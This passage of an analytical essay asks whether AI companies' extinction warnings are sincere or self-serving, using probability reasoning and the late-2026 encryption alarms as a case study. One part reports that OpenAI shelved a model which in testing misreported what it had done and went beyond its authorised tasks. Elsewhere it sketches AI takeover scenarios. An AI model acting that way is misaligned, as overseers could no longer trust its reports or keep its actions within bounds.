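The communication scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a careful version of this argument. He argues that AI companies need enormous investment, which investors will provide only for an enormously powerful technology. Warnings that AI could end civilization make it sound that powerful, and customers may conclude that it can also handle everyday tasks such as email. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But he accepts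 that the risks can be real, and he says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not".

This makes his argument hard to refute, but it also limits what the argument can show. If a warning works as advertising whether or not it is true, its value as advertising is no evidence that it is false. Serazio also studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. When companies pay to reach consumers, they apparently prefer to promote practical help, such as help with a book club. Any sales pitch based on fear is more likely aimed at investors and large business customers, as Axios suggested in March 2026. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before, though its investors may have cared much more about its products than its warnings.

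Anthropic repeated its warning to investors on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. The filing says that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 38 such pages out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, or at most 15%. But companies have to disclose risks to investors, and a cautious lawyer would list extinction even if she thought it very unlikely. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the list also includes Amodei's reputation. The founders' letter in the same filing is better evidence for Serazio, because in it Anthropic presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI.

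### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation that an AI company was using fear to shape regulation came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading and called AI a "real and mysterious creature" (the latter quoted by 404 Media).

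Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that within a week Amodei had rebutted the charge and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended the company.

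In August 2026, Sacks attacked a plan for a body that would test and approve AI models before release, and explained how it would lead to regulatory capture. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Developers would wait in line, perhaps for years, and he argued that large companies can withstand a long wait better than small ones. In the remarks collected by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side, he never says that the dangers are imaginary. He objects mainly to how they are framed. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass job loss "legitimate things to worry about", but complained that Anthropic picked the most sensational version of each concern.

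People with quite different politics share Sacks's suspicion. The antimonopoly writer Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks letting AI companies decide how they are governed is a more immediate danger than the machines. The two would probably disagree about most actual bills, because Sacks fears too much regulation, while Stoller is worried about the wrong people doing the regulating.

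The details of proposed laws are better evidence of regulatory capture than anyone's tone. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. That would burden the leading companies and spare start-ups, although opponents object that a regulator could later change the thresholds. Anthropic had also been showing legislators its own draft bill. After it leaked, thezvi described it in *AI #191* as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with paperwork would presumably ask for a stricter law. It might ask for a weaker one to reduce its own burden, which is also self-interested but is a different accusation from trying to hamper rivals.

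The third alleged motive is to divert attention from the responsibility of AI's makers. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI the "ultimate accountability sink" because the more people discuss what a machine might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign that headlines about extinction make readers less worried about present harms. This is some evidence that such a diversion would fail, but it can't show whether anyone intended one.

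### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called all of these stories "clearly false". He gave three reasons: experts who don't work for the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's unaffiliated experts include the mostly academic researchers who answered a large survey, and two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Alexander also cites people who left AI companies and then warned about AI. These examples refute the crude claim that only people selling AI are afraid of it.

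Alexander also claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or former employees. A list of names can't establish that, because it leaves out everyone who left quietly or never worried. To test the claim, a researcher would have to compare the proportion of worried people in each group. The groups also overlap. Alexander lists Paul Christiano as someone who left OpenAI, but Christiano has since joined its board.

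Shared worry may also come from a shared social circle, like the one Alexander's own history describes. In 2013 Amodei debated strategy at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Christiano worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI and wrote a paper with him. Elon Musk attended an early AI safety conference in Puerto Rico and then agreed to donate $10 million to the cause. The Contrarian adds that think tanks in this movement, including Yudkowsky's, have received many millions of dollars from Silicon Valley. People who have argued with and funded one another for over a decade are not independent witnesses, even if they are sincere. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the industry has promoted a myth of its own genius for so long that it now seems to believe it.

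Social ties among the people warning about AI are a reason to count their warnings as fewer independent judgments than they appear, but not to dismiss them. Experts in any subject know each other, and worried people may have found each other because they were already worried. Social ties also don't easily explain the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the technology, had good reason to be proud of it, and became prominent critics late in their careers.

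Alexander has strong evidence that the leaders worried early. Besides the 2013 debate, he cites a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an ordinary OpenAI employee, hoped that competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in the field. All three expressed these concerns before they founded their AI companies, so they cannot have invented them to promote those companies.

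People can exaggerate even a sincere belief once they profit from it. A doctor who has always believed in vitamins may start to recommend larger doses after he buys a vitamin company. Amodei's views in 2013 have little bearing on his September 2026 warning about a swarm of AI agents, which depends on recent evidence about what such agents can do. Those early views also don't rebut Sacks's complaint, since he accepted that the concerns could be legitimate but objected to the size and immediacy of the claims.

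Altman's 2015 post does not fully support Alexander either. In it, Altman wrote that regulation would ideally slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". He doubtless meant it, but a founder who sincerely thinks he is one of the good guys can want the rules that Sacks fears. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses Anthropic both of using warnings of doom to promote its share sale and of wanting to control the technology, but grants that most people who warn about AI are sincere.

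There is a fair amount of support for the claim that warning of extinction would be a bad advertising plot. Frightening statements put off consumers and voters, and may lead to laws that cost the companies money. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes another drawback, government hostility. Zvi points out that AI companies, Anthropic especially, discourage their employees from talking about extinction, which would make little sense if they were using it to advertise. A company might want only its chief executive to deliver such a message, but then it should not be pleased when a departing employee sets off the biggest reaction.

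Still, a strategy that is foolish for the industry may benefit one company, if investors reward it more than voters punish it, and executives sometimes act foolishly anyway. Alexander's point about stupidity also applies only to a deliberate scheme, which Serazio's argument doesn't require. Suppose a hundred founders hold a range of honest views about AI, and investors give the most money to those who think it will transform the world. The best-funded founders will tend to be people who sincerely believe in its immense power, for good or ill, without anyone having lied.

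### Who gains from calm

Reassuring speakers have interests too. Jensen Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could cost it sales. Rules that require approval before release would hurt companies that release open models, which anyone can download and run. Sacks is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo observed when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. That company is betting on a different approach from the one the leading chatbot makers use, so LeCun gains if people think the chatbot makers' systems are less powerful than advertised.

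Reassuring claims about AI also have organised support. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated have been spreading the claim that worries about AI safety are a "psyop" (psychological operation). He concedes that the other side also has many well-funded groups.

As with the warnings, a speaker who benefits from public calm may still be sincere. Huang said on Ezra Klein's podcast that he regards AI safety as an engineering problem and expects the developers to solve it. In *AI #188*, thezvi thinks many of Huang's claims are untrue, but that Huang seems to believe some of them sincerely. He adds that Huang turns into a "safety hawk" if the developers can't solve the problems, because Huang is used to chips, which have to be safe and work every time.

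A listener who ignores Amodei because Anthropic gains from fear should, by the same reasoning, ignore Huang because Nvidia gains from calm. That leaves her with whatever she believed before either spoke. People often discount the warnings and then treat the reassuring view as the default, but that view needs evidence too. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI's bosses may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also be deadly, since the two are "not mutually exclusive".

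### How far should a warning change a listener's mind?

Some interested speakers are more informative than others, so ignoring them all is too crude. The difference can be measured with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change a reader's confidence in the claim, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more that confidence should change.

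Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A speaker who profits from alarm would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 100, and the speaker warns in 90 of those. It is not real in the other 900, and he warns in 540 of those. Of the 630 warnings, 90 are about real dangers, so a warning should raise the listener's belief from 10% to 90 ÷ 630, or about 14%.

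A reluctant speaker, who loses something by warning, might do so with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. Across 100 real dangers and 900 unreal ones, he would give 50 warnings about real dangers and 90 about unreal ones. His warning therefore raises the probability that a danger is real from 10% to 50 ÷ 140, or about 36%.

| | Eager speaker | Reluctant speaker |
|---|---|---|
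| Probability of a warning if the danger is real | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a warning if it is not | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 1.5 | 5 |
| Belief after a warning (from 10%) | 14% | 36% |
| Belief after silence (from 10%) | 3% | 6% |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often AI executives would warn of dangers that weren't real, and people who disagree about Amodei's character will choose different numbers for him. The example shows that even a self-interested warning should usually raise belief in the danger a little. The warning would be uninformative only if the speaker were equally likely to give it whether or not the danger was real. The reluctant speaker warns of only half of the real dangers, but his warnings are more informative because he rarely gives one without cause.

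The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose a chip seller has a 0.95 probability of saying that all is well if there is no danger, and a 0.8 probability if there is. His reassurance should lower a 10% belief in danger only to about 8.6%. If he warned of danger instead, the ratio would be 0.2 ÷ 0.05, or 4, and the belief should rise to about 31%. People are right to take more notice when a speaker speaks against his own interest.

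Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that the speakers reached their views independently. A second reluctant speaker's warning would raise the listener's belief from 36% to about 74% if he reached his view separately, but should leave it at 36% if he only repeated what the first had told him. Most of the experts in Alexander's milieu probably formed their views partly on their own and partly from each other.

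### Forfeited money and an unreleased model

Acts that require sacrifice are usually better evidence than words. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic, according to Alexander. Zvi reports that Robert O'Callahan left Google, where he enjoyed his work, because his team was developing chips to make AI faster and cheaper and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

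Giving up a job or a large sum of money to warn about AI is good evidence of sincerity, because someone only pretending to be afraid would be unlikely to do it. It is weaker evidence of danger, because people also make great sacrifices for false beliefs. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. Someone already rich can spare a few million, and a public resignation can bring admiration, a book contract or a job at a non-profit. Resignations also make news, while colleagues who know much the same facts and stay do not. Their staying is weak evidence against the danger, since they are paid to stay.

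A company can also do something costly. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe, but had become better at finishing its work.

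OpenAI withheld a model, which would be strange if it talked about safety only to sell products. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. But OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to withhold it. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a defective product, and business customers would be unhappy with it. The company was under scrutiny after its models had broken into Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database, so another incident might have hurt it far more than a delay.

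The delay may also have done OpenAI little commercial harm. According to thezvi, OpenAI kept refining the underlying model and released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it pitched as approaching Astra's quality at a much lower price. The shelving is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI found real faults in this model and took them seriously, but it has very little bearing on whether AI will kill everyone.

### Testimony, arguments and measurements

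A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take his word for something. If Amodei says he has seen alarming results inside Anthropic, or Huang says the developers will solve the problem, a listener who can't check should ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false. If so, the statement may be worth almost nothing as evidence.

A speaker's interest matters less when the claim rests on an argument, because anyone can examine the argument. Sacks argues that compulsory testing would create a queue that favours large companies. Whether he is right depends on how many models would need approval, how long each test would take and which companies would be exempt. His investments are a reason to check those facts carefully, but they don't change them. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

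A speaker's motive also can't refute a measurement that other people can repeat. But outsiders can't repeat many measurements of AI because only the developer has access to the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not name them, as Free Press Journal noted. Outsiders who can't run those tests have to rely partly on OpenAI's honesty. If independent evaluators ran the same tests on the same model and published the results, what OpenAI stood to gain would matter much less.

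## What makes a hopeful or fearful tone warranted before the outcome is known?

Before the outcome is known, a reader can compare a statement's tone with the support its speaker offers. The same tests apply to promises, warnings and dismissals. The words should match a probability, and the tone should reflect the whole range of possible outcomes. The speaker should also say what the forecast depends on, which past cases it resembles, how the outcome would come about, and what observation would change their mind.

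### Words that match a probability

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin found a similar spread for "real possibility" when they surveyed about 1,700 people for a 2018 article.

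US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have since tied their vocabulary to numbers, although they chose different ones.

| Wording | US intelligence analysts | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
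| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

On both scales, a 10% chance of human extinction counts as "very unlikely", and Amodei's 25% chance of things going really badly counts as "unlikely". A speaker who used those words would be accurate but would sound complacent to most listeners. Fixed scales also work less well than their designers hoped. When Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports, people typically took "very likely" to mean well under 90%, even when they could look up the official definition, though printing the numbers beside the words helped.

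The IPCC also reports its confidence separately from likelihood, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This would be useful in the debate about AI, where a person may think extinction is 10% likely but have very little confidence in that figure.

Neither scale has an entry for "could" or "may", the words that public statements about AI use most freely. In September 2025 the executive chairman of Post-Quantum, an encryption company, warned in TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* that AI may threaten encryption before quantum computers do. He gave no probability or date, so although the warning looks prescient fifteen months later, it could hardly have been wrong.

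Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), did better in an earlier warning about quantum computers breaking encryption. He told The Boston Globe in *The race to save our secrets from the computers of the future* (2023) that there might be only a 1% chance of disaster, but that a 1% chance of something catastrophic was worth worrying about. Listeners may think he worried too much, depending on the stakes and the cost of precautions, but they can tell how likely he thought disaster was. The NSA had also stated its uncertainty plainly, writing that it did not know "when or even if" anyone would build a quantum computer able to break such codes, as TechRadar's *NSA doesn't think quantum computers can break public key encryption* reported.

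Dismissals can fail this test too. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". That wording implies a probability near zero. But a few lines earlier he had written that AGI "probably" would not arrive this decade, citing as support one well-known forecaster's move to later dates. A later best guess still leaves some probability on earlier dates, and the forecaster's group revised its dates again in 2026.

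### One vivid story and everything else that could happen

Adding a detail to a story about the future can only make it less likely, because the new detail must happen along with everything else in the story. Yet people tend to think a detailed story is more likely than a vague one, because it is easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and tested professional forecasters for it at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and typically gave 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension of relations. They gave 0.47%, more than three times as much for a narrower event.

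Here is the kind of chain of events found in stories about AI disaster. The probabilities are invented, and each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over most AI research by 2030 | 60% | 60% |
| Progress then speeds up enormously | 50% | 30% |
| The resulting system has aims its makers did not intend | 50% | 15% |
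| Nobody notices in time | 60% | 9% |
| The system can take control permanently | 50% | 4.5% |

Each step has at least a 50% chance, but the whole story has a probability of 4.5%. The same arithmetic applies to hopeful stories. A particular cure needs a discovery, successful trials, approval, manufacture and somebody to pay for it. If each of those has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the cure has about a one in three chance of reaching patients.

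Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps can also make a danger look too small, because the story describes only one way it could happen. If there were three independent routes to disaster, each with a 4.5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 13%. Marcus called AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress, conceivable but far more likely to be wrong than right as described. He is correct, but the same is true of every scenario with that much detail, including a calm one, so we can infer little from it about the chance of an AI disaster in general.

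Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, told Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that "the median outcome for a forecast like this is being totally humiliated". That tone is appropriate for a single story. The tone of Amodei's 25% remark is not warranted, because the remark left no room for middling results.

### What the forecast depends on

Forecasters can explain away any outcome with a vague condition such as "if we act well", so the condition should be one that an observer could check. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), gave such a condition in July 2026, just after Anthropic had published new attacks on encryption that its model Claude had helped to find. Green was hopeful because the world was already replacing its old encryption, so he thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding flaws in the replacements. He added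 that this holds unless AI undermines "all of our hard problems altogether", meaning the mathematical problems that encryption depends on. If cryptographers run out of such problems, everyone will know that his condition has failed.

A speaker can clearly state a condition that is unlikely to hold. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses people. Ishizaki and Sugiyama say openly that the model "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička objects that such unhindered progress is highly unlikely because technology develops within a wider society.

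Jedlička makes a related complaint about two accounts of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. In both, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and workers, voters and governments hardly resist, although they have often resisted earlier technologies. The criticism is fair, because a forecast of slow decline assumes that millions of people will put up with it for years. But Jedlička overreaches when he concludes that the scenarios are unlikely. He shows that events could turn out differently, but not that most of the alternatives are safer. Public reactions can also increase a danger, as in his own example of bank customers whose panic ruins a sound bank.

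### Which past cases count

Anyone who uses a base rate has to decide which past cases resemble AI. Statisticians call the chosen group a reference class, and the three most popular ones lead to quite different predictions.

| Reference class | What happened before | What it suggests about AI | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies, such as electricity | Slow spread, accidents, lost trades, large gains and no extinctions | Disruption that society can adapt to | Earlier machines did not pursue goals or write their own successors |
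| New weapons, such as nuclear bombs | Arms races and use in war, then some restraint (no nuclear attack since 1945) | Deliberate harm, with treaties as a partial remedy | Nearly everyone has a peaceful use for AI, so it is harder to restrict |
| New dominant species, such as humans reaching new continents | Many large animals died out, while some species did very well | Loss of control and perhaps extinction | Nobody designed humans to be useful to mammoths |

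None of these settles the matter, because people disagree about whether AI belongs in the class. A careful person might spread her confidence over all three. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that technologies are the right comparison, 20% for weapons and 10% for species, and that the classes imply a risk of catastrophe of 0.5%, 5% and 50%. Her overall risk is 0.35% + 1% + 5%, or about 6.4%, and nearly four fifths of it comes from the comparison she thinks least likely to be right. If she cut the weight on species to 2% and moved the other 8 points to technologies, the total would fall to 2.4%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two reasonable people who agree about the history of electricity can disagree widely about the risk from AI, and why they should focus their debate on whether AI resembles a new species.

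Even a single class of past cases can support several lessons. Jedlička uses the history of weapons to argue that people remain in control of technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Another writer could use the same history to show how often people walk through the door. Jedlička passes this test because he names his cases and says he uses them mainly to illustrate recurring patterns, without claiming that AI will repeat them.

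Gerstell was clear about probability, but he fails this test. He told The Boston Globe that quantum code-breaking was potentially "a completely different kind of problem" from any we had faced, in which case no past case would count for or against him. But some past cases are relevant. Cryptographers have had to retire trusted methods before, including SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers published a theoretical weakness in it in 2005, and nobody demonstrated a full practical attack until 2017.

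### A mechanism, and a reason to change one's mind

A columnist for TechCentral.ie, who notes that he doesn't work in AI, wrote in December 2026 that he had seen no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI would permanently crash the economy or wipe out life on earth. He may well be right, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him, so readers can't tell whether he looked for it and found none or would reject any evidence. Many people who fear AI make the opposite mistake and treat every event as confirmation.

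Two long works published in April 2025 do much better, and they reach opposite conclusions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They don't use "normal" to mean minor or harmless. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and adopting them, and argue that the later stages have their own speed limits. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to be slower still wherever mistakes are dangerous. In their view, this leaves people time to find faults and write rules, and many jobs will come to consist of supervising AI.

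Several kinds of evidence could refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions with ordinary experiments. Rapid adoption in high-risk work would also count against their view. Their broader claim is harder to refute, because its timescale is "decades" and a defender could always point to some industry that was still slow.

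AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors, describes a much faster mechanism. AI companies use their systems to speed up AI research, and each system helps build a better one. Alexander told Patel that company heads were predicting AGI within a few years and people thought this was crazy, so he and his co-authors wanted to fill in the steps between today's chatbots and AGI. The story splits in mid-2027 into a race that ends in human extinction and a slowdown that goes much better.

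AI 2027 places its events in particular months, which makes them easy to check, and its writers have already graded the early part. But a missed date wouldn't show that the mechanism it describes is wrong, since the same events could happen in the same way two years late. A better test of the mechanism is whether AI progress speeds up sharply once AI systems do most of the research. If it doesn't, because experiments still take months or there are not enough chips, that would count against AI 2027. If it does, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though they could still argue that hospitals and banks will adopt the results slowly.

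### Stating uncertainty without a slant

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the chairmanship of Yoshua Bengio, is a good model of neutral wording. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy could slow it, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. A newspaper could alarm readers by reporting only the possible acceleration, or soothe them by reporting only the possible slowdown, and be accurate either way. The report avoids both slants by giving each direction a cause that readers can watch for.

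They treat jobs in much the same way, first presenting the early evidence about employment and then, separately, economists' disagreement about what comes next.

This neutral wording leaves out how likely each outcome is. "Plausible" is no more precise than "could", and a reader who needs to make a decision would want to know whether dramatic acceleration has a 5% or a 50% chance. There may have been no agreed estimate, and an invented one would be worse. But a list of possibilities without probabilities can make a remote one look as likely as a probable one, so balanced wording does not by itself pass the first test.

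### The encryption warnings of November and December 2026

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. RSA, one of the most common systems, is secure because multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the result is impractical for existing computers. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem that is also hard to reverse. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so governments were already moving to "post-quantum" systems designed to resist one. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move high-value systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on their use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

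The new alarm began with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. On 24 November he mentioned "many, many rumours" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. The next day he wrote that he was "virtually certain" the AI companies had results that would break some encryption now in use. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) also reports that he was much less confident about what the results were, and that he said what he was nearly sure of fell far short of fast factoring. On 27 November he added that he had specific information about only one coming result, a theoretical advance that would not endanger systems in use.

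Aaronson did well to separate what he knew from what he had heard, but his word for the results, "bombshell", was bound to spread further than his caveats. On 28 November the Guardian reported that AI companies' discoveries could disrupt the security of banks and governments "in as soon as a few months". The same article also included a very different possibility, which ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי* recounts. An AI might have proved that no shortcut for breaking the codes exists, in which case secrets would be safer than people had thought. Because the article allows for both outcomes, it gives little support to such a frightening summary.

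On 2 December the NSA confirmed part of the story, announcing that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*). It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, then backed the government's advice to upgrade encryption. Judging by WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, the companies did not claim in their letter that anyone has broken encryption.

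Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards that the US government recommends. The companies withheld their methods, and neither they nor the agencies named the affected systems. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Prince was advising people on what to assume, and his company sells security, so his statement does not confirm the rumour about factoring.

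According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said that the NSA's warning about these weaknesses concerned a different discovery from the one in a paper Anthropic published on 30 November. That paper describes a possible quantum attack on some post-quantum encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that reviewers regarded the danger from the published method as largely hypothetical for now.

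ITPro concluded that the NSA disagreed with a statement it had itself signed. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro a better explanation, which is that the two statements answer different questions. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them years later, once they have a way to break the code. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. Let S be the number of years a secret must last, M the years needed to replace the encryption, and T the years until an attack works. Some secrets will leak if

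S + M > T.

Suppose a hospital's encryption could be broken in ten years, and the hospital needs four years to upgrade it. If the hospital sends a medical record just before the upgrade is finished, and the record must stay private for 20 years, it has to remain secret until year 24. A spy who intercepted it could read it from year 10. A password that expires within a week would be safe. An organisation with long-lived secrets may therefore need to hurry even though nobody can break its encryption today.

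The agencies gave no estimate of T and no probability, so their warning only partly passes the test of wording. Stuart Madnick of MIT said he could not tell whether the danger was a week or a year away, according to TRT Haber's *Panik yapmayın ama bu bir tatbikat değil*. The warning therefore uses "significant" in place of a number that the NSA either lacks or won't publish. The agencies did better on conditions, because they told people what would reduce the danger. They also outlined a plausible mechanism, but without the details others would need to examine it.

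Past cases support taking the warning seriously without assuming the worst. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described a significant attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Claimed breakthroughs can also turn out to be wrong. Schneier's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* describes a paper that seemed to show a quantum attack on an important family of post-quantum systems. Eight days later, two researchers independently found a fatal mistake in it.

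Outsiders can't check the secret findings in that way. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but said it posed no immediate danger, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His statement is more credible than an AI company's because he has no model to sell, but outsiders still have to take his word for it.

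The case also complicates the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, because slow adoption, usually a reason for calm about AI, is part of the danger here. One capable attacker with a mathematical shortcut is enough to do harm, but the defence has to spread through the economy, and it meets all the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Gongora writes that organisations accept that the threat is real, agree that they must act, and then ask whether it can wait a few more years.

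The call to upgrade was warranted on the public evidence. The upgrade was already due because of quantum computers, and the new findings, if real, only bring the deadline closer. The suggestion of disruption within months was not warranted, because the people quoted in support of it did not know what the companies had found. It also would not be refuted if spring 2027 passed without disruption, since "could" and "as soon as" allow for that. OpenAI and Anthropic made a firmer commitment when they said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Cryptographers can properly test the alarm when the companies publish their methods. If they then find an error, or show that the attack would need an impossible amount of computing, the NSA will have overstated the threat from AI, though the threat from quantum computers will remain.

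## How likely must a disaster be before an alarm is justified?

Glenn Gerstell thought even a 1% chance of catastrophe was worth worrying about. Whether he was right depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, what we would give up to take precautions, and how well they would work. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

### The cost-loss threshold

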